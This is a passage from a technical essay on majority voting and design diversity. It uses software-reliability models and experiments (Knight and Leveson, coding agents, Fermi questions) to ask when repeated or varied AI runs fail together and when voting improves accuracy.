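This holds if the chance of a correct answer is nearer to one half on the hard questions than on the easy ones, and if the first two extra votes raise accuracy. For the system with one open problem in ten, the formula gives 3.0, so three runs are best. Chen and colleagues print a theorem alongside the formula with the inequality for α reversed, which would imply that this system's accuracy never falls. The step-by-step formula in their proof gives the peak correctly.

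Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while its accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses. Llama's results are less surprising, because it was barely better than guessing among four options.

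Voting corrects fewer errors in stronger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for leading 2025 models on the American law school admission test, with votes taken over five runs of each model. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 scored 97.4% with or without voting, and the few errors by the strongest models were identical in all five runs. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 answers and making no correct answer wrong. So voting removed GPT-5's occasional slips but not its errors on questions with a difficulty near 1.

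*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found a similarly small gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics, from 98% with one run to 99.6% with 15. A weaker Gemini model's accuracy fell slightly beyond 15 runs, but this is poor evidence that voting can reduce accuracy, because Loo used only 250 questions and had a second model choose the final answer instead of simply counting votes.

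### When wrong answers scatter

When a question has only two possible answers, all the wrong versions agree. A research question may have thousands of possible answers, so the wrong votes may be split among many of them. If they are, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes under *plurality voting*, in which the most common answer wins.

Suppose each run is right 40% of the time. If every wrong run gives the same wrong answer, a three-run vote is right 35% of the time, and a very large vote is almost never right. If the wrong runs split evenly between two answers, 30% each, a three-run vote is right 42% of the time (settling ties at random), and a very large vote is almost always right. The difficulty is 0.6 in both cases, so difficulty alone no longer determines whether voting helps. Liu proves that pairs of cases like these exist for every success rate between one third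 and one half.

The dividing line can therefore be much lower than a 50% success rate. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, show that with r possible outputs, the most common output is the most likely to be correct as long as each version succeeds with probability above 1/r. With four outputs, anything above 25% is enough. But their calculation assumes that versions fail independently and that all wrong outputs are equally likely. One of Chen and colleagues' fact-checking questions breaks the second assumption. GPT-3.5 chose the correct one of four options 34% of the time, well above 25%, but chose a particular wrong option 56% of the time, so a vote over many of its answers gets the question wrong.

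In general, a large plurality vote is right on exactly those questions where the correct answer is the most common one. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) ran Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, 256 times on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single run was right about 27% of the time. The model was right in more than half its runs on only 20% of the problems, and under the two-outcome formula a large vote would be right only on those. The plurality vote was in fact right on 45%, a level it reached by about 64 runs.

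Voting helped this model considerably, and more than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong. On another 43% of the problems, the correct answer appeared at least once but was not the most common, so finding it would require checking the answers rather than counting them. Whether voting would find the correct answer to a hard research question depends on the matching rate s as well as on θ, because wrong runs can outvote correct ones only by agreeing with each other.

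## Do deliberately different methods escape the problem?

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, all versions come from one population, so a question that is hard for one is equally hard for the rest. A project manager can try to change this through what engineers call *forced diversity*, such as telling one team to write in C and the other in Pascal, or giving them different algorithms. A researcher does much the same by asking for an algebraic proof and then a geometric one, or by using AI systems from two companies. If the two methods have trouble with different questions, the second may succeed where the first fails.

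### Two difficulty functions

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this case. For them, a method is the set of conditions under which people produce a version, such as the language, the tools and the testing. Each method makes some programs more likely than others, so each has its own difficulty function. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a version made by method A fails on question x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. The teams still work separately, so on any given question both versions fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over the question profile gives

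P(both fail) = E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The first term is the product rule. The covariance is positive if the questions that are harder than average for A also tend to be harder than average for B, and negative if they tend to be easier than average for B. If A and B have the same difficulty function, the covariance is its variance, which gives the Eckhardt–Lee formula again. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two different methods could fail together less often than the product rule predicts. Salako and Strigini point out that the two methods never fail together if every question has a difficulty of zero for at least one of them.

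For example, suppose half the questions are about algebra and half about geometry. Method A is good at algebra and method B is good at geometry:

| Questions | A fails | B fails | Two runs of A both fail | A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Geometry | 50% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 13% | 5% |

The product rule gives a 9% chance that both runs fail. For two runs of A the chance is 13%, and the difference of four percentage points is the variance. For one run of A and one of B it is 5%, four points below the product rule. A benchmark that reported only average error rates would show no difference between A and B, and so no reason to use both.

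### Questions that are hard for both

Now suppose a tenth of the questions are hard for both methods, with a difficulty of 0.9, and the rest are split equally between algebra and geometry as before.

| Questions | Share | Two runs of A both fail | A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 45% | 1% | 5% |
| Geometry | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Hard for both | 10% | 81% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 19.8% | 12.6% |

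The mixed pair is still better overall, but 64% of its joint failures now come from the hard tenth of questions, where switching methods does not help.

The overall figures don't show this. Each method fails on 36% of the questions, so the product rule predicts a joint failure rate of 12.96%, slightly above the true rate of 12.6%. Someone who saw this close match and applied the prediction to a hard question would expect both methods to fail about 13% of the time, but both fail 81% of the time.

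The benefit of the second method also depends on how common questions that are hard for both methods are. It removes 62% of the joint failures when there are no such questions, 36% when they make up a tenth of the total, and only 9% when they make up half. The covariance is negative when they make up less than a ninth of the total and positive when they make up more, even though the methods stay the same.

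Methods can look very different and still share their hard cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, discuss two differently written programs that run on identical operating systems. Both copies of the operating system can fail together, even though the programs send them different requests, which should rarely trigger the same fault at the same time. If too many external events arrive at once, both programs may make so many nested calls that they fill the memory set aside for them. This overload is difficult for the operating system whichever program is running, so both copies are more likely to fail.

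### Swapping programs and questions

Questions and programs can swap roles, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) shows that hardware components and their operating environments can also swap roles.

Any result about two programs and one question therefore has a counterpart about one program and two questions. The two methods become two question profiles, one containing only algebra and the other only geometry. Suppose half the programs that a team might write fail on 10% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions, and the other half do the reverse. If a randomly chosen program fails on an algebra question, the chance that it fails on another algebra question rises from 30% to 43%. The chance that it fails on a geometry question falls from 30% to 17%, because the failure suggests that the program is one of those that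 are good at geometry.

So a program's poor results in one field may be a good sign for its results in another. This requires that programs strong in one field tend to be weak in the other. If some programs are better than others at everything, a failure in one field makes failure in the other more likely.

### When a mixed pair is the better choice

Write AA for two runs of method A, BB for two runs of B, and AB for one of each. Squaring the difference between the two difficulty functions and averaging gives

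P(AB fails) = ½[P(AA fails) + P(BB fails)] − ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²],

where a pair fails if both its versions fail. A square is never negative, so a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two matching pairs. The improvement comes entirely from questions on which the difficulties differ.

Littlewood states the resulting theorem for the case of indifference, where AA and BB are equally likely to fail. AB is then at least as good as either. The same reasoning applies when someone doesn't know which matching pair is better, because choosing between AA and BB by coin toss gives the average of their failure rates, and AB's failure rate is no higher than that average.

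Equal average error rates do not guarantee this. Littlewood and colleagues overstate the case when they write that a mixed pair will always be more reliable if the reliability of the individual versions stays the same. Suppose method A instead fails on 25% of algebra questions and 35% of geometry questions, while B fails on 10% and 50%. Both still average 30%. Two runs of A fail together on 9.25% of questions, two runs of B on 13%, and the mixed pair on 10%, so two runs of A are the best choice. Two AI systems with the same benchmark score may therefore fail to meet the condition. Checking it requires running each system twice and comparing how often both of its runs are wrong.

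The condition isn't necessary, though. Littlewood gives a hypothetical example with two types of hardware component. The estimated joint failure rates are unequal, at 9.06% for AA and 7.56% for BB, but the mixed pair still has a lower rate than both, at 6.56%. That is more than twice the 2.88% that the product rule gives. When covariance is positive, a mixed pair can fail together much more often than independence would predict and still be the best pair available.

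With more versions than methods, the best plan is to spread the methods as evenly as possible. Suppose a project has three methods and can afford five versions, and one success is enough. Littlewood and Miller proved that AABBC is then at least as good as AAABC, provided that exchanging the methods' labels would not change anyone's estimate of the failure rates. The proof needs only one more step than the result for pairs. AAABC fails with probability E[θ_A³θ_Bθ_C], and by the condition ABBBC is equally likely to fail. The average of the two is

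E[θ_Aθ_Bθ_C × ½(θ_A² + θ_B²)].

Since ½(θ_A² + θ_B²) is never less than θ_Aθ_B, this average is at least E[θ_A²θ_B²θ_C], the failure probability of AABBC.

These results assume the researcher doesn't know which method suits the question. Littlewood notes that the preference reverses if they do. In the original example, a researcher who recognises an algebra question should run A twice, because both runs fail together only 1% of the time, compared with 5% for a mixed pair. For geometry they should run B twice. On a question that is hard for both methods, every pair fails 81% of the time, so knowing the kind of question doesn't help them choose.

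### Why diversity can harm a vote

One success is enough only if somebody can recognise it. If the researcher has to go with the majority of three versions, using different methods can make the result worse, even if the methods are equally reliable.

Suppose three methods always answer the same 70% of questions correctly, and the other 30% fall into three equally common groups. In each group, a different method never fails and the other two fail 90% of the time. Each method therefore fails on 18% of all questions.

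| Arrangement | All versions wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 18% | 18% |
| Three versions by one method | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| One version by each method | 0% | 24.3% |

The three different methods never all fail on the same question, so they always succeed if one correct version is enough. But they also have the worst majority-vote result in the table. With a single method, most failures happen three at a time and fall on the same 20% of questions. With three methods, at most two versions fail together, but the failures are spread over 30% of questions, and two wrong versions are enough to make the majority wrong.

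Littlewood and colleagues report that there are cases in which a vote among versions made by different methods is worse than a vote among versions made by one method, which in turn is worse than no diversity at all. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for identifying the best two-out-of-three system that relied only on conditions that people could verify in practice.

The best mix of AI systems for research therefore depends on what the researcher will do with the answers. A varied pool is more likely to contain a correct derivation, but its most common answer may be less likely to be correct. If the wrong answers all differ from one another, they can't outvote a single correct one.

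### A different but weaker method

The theorems about pairs assume that neither method has a clear advantage. In practice, the most unusual method available may also be the least reliable. Suppose A fails, as before, on 10% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions, each kind making up half the total, and a researcher is choosing a method for the second run:

| Second method | Fails on algebra | Fails on geometry | Average | Fails together with A |
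|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 10% | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 45% | 10.5% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 60% | 14% |

C is a good method to pair with A, although it makes 50% more errors than A. D is a poor one, even though its covariance with A is negative and it does better than A on geometry, where A is weakest. The product rule predicts that A and D fail together on 18% of questions, and they actually do so on 14%, but running A twice is still more reliable. The pair can easily beat the product rule's prediction because D's high failure rate makes that prediction high.

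The value of a second method depends on how often it fails on the questions that the first one got wrong. When A has failed on a question, another run of A also fails 43% of the time, C 35% and D 47%. C's overall error rate of 45% would have made it look like a worse choice than another run of A.

Two weaker methods can also make the best pair, as Littlewood and colleagues note. Suppose one method never fails on algebra but fails on 70% of geometry questions, and another does the reverse. Each fails on 35% of questions, which is worse than A or B, but the two never fail on the same question.

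Littlewood and Strigini suggest first removing weaknesses that bring no compensating strength. In their example, a project has one program in C and one in Pascal, and C checks less strictly that a program uses each type of data correctly. Adding stricter checks to C makes the two methods more alike, but is worth doing if the checks simply prevent mistakes. The checks could do harm if they make some routines much harder to write, because C might then have been the better language for exactly the cases in which Pascal programs tend to fail. Denying one AI system a calculator just to make it different from another would likewise gain little.

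It is hard to know which weaknesses to keep. Littlewood and colleagues observe that engineers seldom know the strengths of different methods in detail. They usually know about the mistakes people make, but not how often those mistakes cause failures in use. Even if they know how two languages differ and how two testing methods differ, they can't infer how much the four combinations of language and testing method differ from one another.

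### When nobody knows which method is better

If one method is much worse than the other but nobody knows which, forcing a project to use both protects it against choosing the bad one twice. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, calculate how strong this protection is in the worst case.

They ask how likely a pair of programs is to miss a reliability target, such as having no faults at all. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that a program made by each method misses the target, with A the better method and k = q_A/q_B. A pair can miss the target only if both its programs do. In the worst case, two programs that miss the target always make a pair that misses it too, because the better program's failures are all shared. If the manager requires one program by each method, the worst-case probability is q_Aq_B. If the teams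 choose freely, and each picks A with probability α, it is (αq_A + (1 − α)q_B)². Free choice gives the lower figure only if

α > 1/(1 + √k).

Suppose a program made by method B is ten times as likely to miss the target as one made by method A, so k = 0.1. Letting the teams choose freely is then preferable only if they pick the better method more than 76% of the time. If they pick it half the time, their worst-case risk is about three times as high as with one program by each method.

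Forcing diversity can also reduce the worst-case risk by more than it can raise it. If teams free to choose pick A 70% of the time, forcing them to use both methods can raise that risk by at most 19%, whatever the value of k. But if B is bad enough, the risk from free choice can be many times larger than the risk from using both methods.

Popov and colleagues illustrate the bound with programs that people wrote for an online mathematics problem, 217 in C and 29 in Pascal. For two programs picked at random, the worst-case chance that the pair is faulty is 3.9%, compared with 2.2% for one program in each language. The actual figures were lower, at 2.3% and 1.6%, because some pairs of faulty programs never failed on the same input. Only three of the Pascal programs were faulty, which is a small sample for comparing the languages.

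The bound is less helpful if there is strong evidence about which method is better. Using the better method for both programs then reduces the worst-case risk by a further factor of k. But it gives up the hope that the two programs will fail on different inputs, which was the main reason for using different methods. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that predicts how far a real pair will be from the worst case, so the model alone isn't enough to make the choice.

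For two runs of an AI system on a single question, the same algebra gives the exact probability that both fail, not just a worst case. Suppose the question can be worded in two ways, and the system fails 10% of the time with one wording and 50% with the other. As in the earlier example of a clarification sent to two teams, both runs fail more often when they share one randomly chosen wording (13% of the time) than when the wording is chosen separately for each run (9%). Using each wording once lowers the probability to 5%.

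Salako and Strigini prove a general version of the first improvement. If two otherwise identical projects are subject to the same random influence, drawing it separately for each never increases their average joint failure rate. The second improvement is to make the influences opposite, so that whatever hinders one version helps the other. They suggest a manager could do this by letting two teams choose their own algorithms but forbidding them to choose the same one.

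### Evidence for negative covariance

If engineers could show that the covariance between two methods is negative, the product rule would be safe to use, because the true joint failure rate would be lower than the rule predicts. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental data. It was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in data from an experiment by Knight and Ammann, who had deliberately planted errors in programs.

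The second result shows that negative covariance is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues call the case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. Small differences in how people work are probably not enough to produce negative covariance. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) conclude that minor changes to the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that make programs fail together.

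Negative covariance may be easier to achieve between ways of finding faults than between ways of writing programs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same formulas to a single program that engineers examine twice. The difficulty of a fault is the probability that a technique misses it. Repeating one technique brings diminishing returns, since the faults it missed the first time are mostly the ones it is bad at finding. A different technique, such as inspecting the code after testing it, may be good at finding those faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues think engineers have a better chance of obtaining and predicting such benefits with fault-finding techniques than with separately written programs.

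Estimating the covariance in the contrived example took 13 programs made by one method and 29 by the other. For two AI systems, a researcher can run each once on several hundred questions with known answers, then estimate the covariance as the share of questions both get wrong minus the product of their error rates. The researcher should calculate it separately for the hard questions, because the overall figure can be close to zero even when the two systems nearly always fail together on those.

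## What have experiments with redundant programs found?

If some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs should fail together more often than the product rule predicts, and in most experiments that tested this, they did. Voting usually still improved reliability, but by less than if the programs' failures had been independent.

### Twenty-seven programs by students

Knight and Leveson gave the same requirements for a small anti-missile system to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks whether each of 15 conditions holds. Most of the conditions are geometric, such as whether points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote in Pascal and could consult any book but were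 not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 true-or-false outputs for each input with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed. The programs averaged about 700 failures each, and the worst, with 9,656, accounted for half of the total.

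In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The expected number, by Shape of Code's calculation, was 127 if the programs failed independently. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

That count understates the problem, because an input on which eight programs fail counts the same as one on which two fail. The Eckhardt–Lee formula is about the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail, which can be calculated from the published data. Exactly two programs failed on 551 inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and so on up to eight programs on two inputs. An average pair therefore failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, roughly 36 times the 0.36 in a million that the product rule gives.

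However, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right on every one of the million inputs. As far as 27 programs can show, difficulty was below one half on every input, and in that case adding versions to a vote always helps.

Critics objected that the programmers were students and that the development process was too casual. Knight and Leveson replied that one participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that this participant's program had failures that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience. Every correlated failure also involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't be the explanation. In a larger project, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues,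 1991), teams at four universities wrote 20 programs for an aircraft's inertial guidance, and these did not fail independently either.

### What the votes gained

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged the results of every possible three-program vote among the students' 27 programs. On average, a single program failed 698 times in a million and a vote failed 37 times, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. Without the worst program, the factor was 11. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed only about once in a million.

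Littlewood and colleagues warn that some of these votes were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. This was hard to avoid because six of the programs never failed. But it means that a project that paid for three programs could have ended up with a worse system than a project that paid for one and was lucky.

The 20 guidance programs gave much less consistent results. The experimenters tested them under six conditions, which differed in the sensor failures they simulated. A vote of three programs was about twice as reliable as a single program in one condition and 64 times as reliable in another. The gain was smallest in the condition where single programs failed least often, 38 times in a million.

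The software engineer Les Hatton argued that voting becomes relatively more valuable as programs improve. The results from the students' programs mostly support this claim. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one by one, to imitate a better development process, the gain from voting fluctuated but rose as high as 92-fold. The guidance programs showed roughly the opposite trend. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult, if possible at all, to tell in advance which trend a project will follow.

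Professional programmers have also taken part in such experiments, though with fewer versions. In one that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a backup version covered about 70% of the first version's failures. All the controlled experiments they knew of in 2001 had found an average gain in reliability.

### A difficulty function measured directly

Twenty-seven programs are too few to measure how hard each input is. Online archives of programming exercises, like the one Bishop and Strigini drew on, have far more. One fairly simple exercise supplied over six thousand programs. Averaging their score functions at each input gives an estimate of the difficulty function. The 2004 estimate was fairly flat, so combining these programs would have helped about as much as independence predicts.

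This happened even though several of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because they contained the same mistake. Shared mistakes break the product rule for the average pair only if they affect some inputs more than others.

The flat difficulty function is weak evidence about serious software. *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution* (Chen and May, 2014) describes the programs in a similar collection as too simple, and far too numerous, to represent any realistic practice. The students' programs had also passed 200 test cases, and testing changes the shape of the difficulty function. A mistake that affects a tenth of all inputs will almost certainly show up in 200 tests, while one that affects a few inputs in ten thousand will probably survive, so the remaining difficulty is concentrated on a few inputs.

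### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues ran their 48 agent-written programs, which follow Knight and Leveson's specification, on a million new random inputs. The table compares these programs with the students' programs. All figures except those in the first two rows are counts per million inputs, and the figures for pairs are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
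|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of an average program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures of an average pair | 13 | 57 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Failures of an average vote of three | 37 | 131 |

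The agents' programs were better than the students' individually but worse in combination. When one program failed, the chance that a second also failed was about 2% for the students' programs and 15% for the agents'. The comparison is rough because the two teams generated their random inputs differently.

The agents' programs had coincident failures on 3.7 times as many inputs as expected, compared with ten times as many for the students' programs, so the agents seem closer to independence by this measure. But an average pair of the agents' programs failed together more than 500 times as often as the product rule predicts. The two measures differ because many of the agents' programs failed on the same small set of inputs.

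Ron and colleagues' totals fit a simple pattern. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others fail together on ten more. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three programs, 5,406 include at least two of the 18, so their majority vote fails 419 times. Another 46 include both of the other two, so their vote fails ten times. The remaining 11,844 sets never fail, which is exactly the number Ron and colleagues report, and the average across all sets matches their figure of 131 failures. Under this pattern, the difficulty in the Eckhardt–Lee model is about 0.375 on those 419 inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else.

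The programs in this group failed together even when they were written in different programming languages. Pascal, Python and Rust programs each had 419 coincident failures among themselves. Changing the agent didn't reliably help either, although the 11 programs written by OpenAI's Codex never failed.

The main cause was a mistake in checking two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right approach is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, the smallest circle around the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gets the opposite result. The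 mistake changed the output on only about four inputs in 10,000, so a program containing it would pass 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

Voting still cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that combining programs written by coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. However, one program failed 10,469 times and caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, if the pattern above is right, the average program fails about 173 times and the average vote about 123 times. Most of the benefit therefore came from outvoting one bad program. This helps when nobody knows which program is bad, but voting does little against a mistake that more than a third of the programs share.

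### Twelve models on contest problems

A single specification may be unusual, so it helps to have results for many. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models, mostly small or inexpensive, wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt and five samples for each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

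If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average if they failed independently. Significantly more failures were shared by 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases. The average excess rose from 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases, partly because there were twice as many edge-case tests, and the same degree of overlap amounts to more standard deviations when there are more tests.

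Nogueira and colleagues defined reliability as the chance of passing every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. They then compared this improvement with what independent failures would have given:

| Programs in the vote | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% of the possible gain | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
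| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

Choosing different models mattered most, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with more copies of themselves. Some pairs did much better than average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five votes. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98. The best pair reached 0.97.

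The share of the possible gain can be misleading on its own, because a vote can remove most failures and still fail far more often than the product rule predicts. By a similar calculation for single inputs, votes of three achieved about 95% of the possible gain with the students' programs and 66% with the coding agents'. Yet votes of the students' programs failed over 30 times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently.

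The selection of problems also limits how far these results apply to hard questions. Nogueira and colleagues excluded 824 problems as too difficult, mostly because fewer than half of the available programs passed even a third of the tests. This was reasonable, since they wanted to compare different mistakes rather than general incapacity. But according to the Eckhardt–Lee model, voting is least likely to help on the problems they excluded.

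### Hard inputs, unclear requirements or a popular mistake

Varying difficulty predicts excess joint failures. But an ambiguous requirement that many programmers misread, or a common misconception, would produce the same count, since both raise θ(x) on the inputs they affect. The cause matters for reducing the failures, because rewriting the requirements removes an ambiguity for every team at once but doesn't help with a problem that is hard even when everyone understands it.

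Ambiguous specifications were a major cause of faults in several early experiments. Bishop describes one with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, in which 10 of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing came from the specification. In another, with experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, comparing the finished programs revealed only faults caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements.

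Flawed specifications can't be the whole explanation, though. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and they judged that none of the common faults came from it. The contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used have precise specifications with a single correct behaviour, and failures still coincided.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis only partly supports this. They found that conditions 3 and 10 were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which affected programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro when the angle was almost exactly at the limit. Many more failures came from a geometric mistake involving the circumcircle, even though the question of whether three points fit inside a circle is unambiguous.

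Programs that share a misconception do not always fail together. Four of the students' programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but with limited precision it gave wrong results in borderline cases. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but Knight and Leveson found only eight inputs on which it made more than one fail.

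The best evidence for difficulty in the ordinary sense is that different mistakes also caused coincident failures. Brilliant and colleagues found that apparently different logical errors in the students' programs led to correlated failures. They concluded that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Misunderstanding one requirement would not explain this. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 redundant programs, likewise reports coincident failures from conceptually unrelated errors. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

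Even this evidence has another possible explanation, because, as Bishop points out, the structure of a program can hide its errors. In the anti-missile task, a condition can be met by any one of many groups of radar points. If a program misjudges one group, the error shows only on inputs where no other group meets the condition.

Suppose an error is visible on a fraction P₀ of inputs, and two programs each make an internal error with probability e, independently. Each program fails with probability eP₀, so the product rule gives e²P₀² for both. The true probability is e²P₀, which is 1/P₀ times as high, because the same inputs reveal errors in both programs. This happens even if those inputs are no harder to reason about. Bishop estimates that this effect could raise joint failures in the anti-missile task by a factor of ten or a hundred, and calls the task something of a worst case. The factor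 of 36 for the students' programs is within that range, so their experiment shows that θ(x) varies, but not how much of the variation comes from the difficulty of the reasoning.

The clearest evidence about AI systems comes from reading the faulty programs, as Nogueira and colleagues did with about 650 of them from 15 problems. In one problem, which depends on how values are arranged on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. But most had the same underlying flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the arrangement itself. The test results alone would have made these programs look much more diverse than they were.

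## Do AI systems fail on the same questions?

Different AI systems fail on the same questions far more often than they would by chance, and separate runs of one system do so even more often. Both facts are compatible with the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models because these assume only that runs are independent once the question is fixed. AI systems meet that assumption better than teams of programmers do, as long as the runs don't share information and several AI models aren't treated as one population.

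### Repeated runs of one model

Separate runs of one fixed model on the same prompt are sampled independently, so their failures are independent given the question. θ(x) already includes the effects of the training they share.

Salako reaches the same conclusion about people. Once a project has picked its two teams, they can produce independent versions even if their programmers learned from the same textbooks, which critics had doubted. The teams' education is then fixed, and their difficulty functions already include any typical errors it causes. Education breaks the independence assumption only before the project picks the teams, because it is then an uncertain influence that could push both teams the same way. A researcher who runs a known model several times is like a project that has already picked its teams.

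With human teams, it is still uncertain whether they were really isolated. Salako considers a task with only two possible programs, π₁ and π₂. If two similar teams work independently, the probabilities that both write π₁, that the first writes π₁ and the second π₂, and that both write π₂ must form a geometric progression, such as 0.49, 0.21 and 0.09. Isolation was the only plausible reason Salako could find for a real project to meet this condition. Separate AI sessions provide that isolation with almost no effort.

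With an answer key, anyone can measure θ(x) by running the system n times on question x and counting the wrong answers, k. The share k/n estimates θ(x). Squaring this share to estimate how often two runs both fail gives a figure that is too high on average, by θ(1 − θ)/n. It is better to use the share of pairs in which both runs failed:

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For ten runs with four failures, this gives 13%, while squaring the observed failure rate gives 16%. Measuring a low difficulty takes many runs. After 20 correct answers in 20 runs, θ(x) could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

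### A test with Fermi questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, directly tested independence given the question. They used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen language models that anyone can download gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. Each team consisted of 2 to 30 runs of the same model, which gave these answers before communicating.

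Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of +2. They then split each error into two parts:

error of a run = the model's average error on that question + a remainder.

The average error represents difficulty here, since every run of the model shares it. If runs are independent given the question, what is left of two teammates' errors after subtracting that average should be uncorrelated. The correlation was close to zero, between −0.010 and +0.032 for every model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked this by building artificial teams, drawn at random from all of a model's answers to a question. Real teams of 30 had almost the same errors as the artificial ones, with a median difference of 0.005 powers of ten.

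Across questions, though, the errors of two runs are strongly correlated. In the median model, the shared part accounts for 91% of the variation in error. If one run greatly overestimates a quantity, the next run probably will too. Writing ρ for this share, the average of N runs is only as good as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

runs with unrelated errors. With ρ = 0.906, thirty runs are worth 1.1. Averaging the answers of 30 runs reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been just as large but equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

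Making the runs more varied hardly helped. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models. This made the answers to a given question spread more than four times as widely, but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most.

The 91% figure may not apply to the best current systems. It comes from fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, which were prompted to answer first and give their reasoning afterwards. A run that reasons at length before answering has more chances to diverge from other runs, so the shared part may be smaller. The near-zero correlation between remainders should still hold, because it follows from the way people produce separate runs.

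### Pooled models and shared notes

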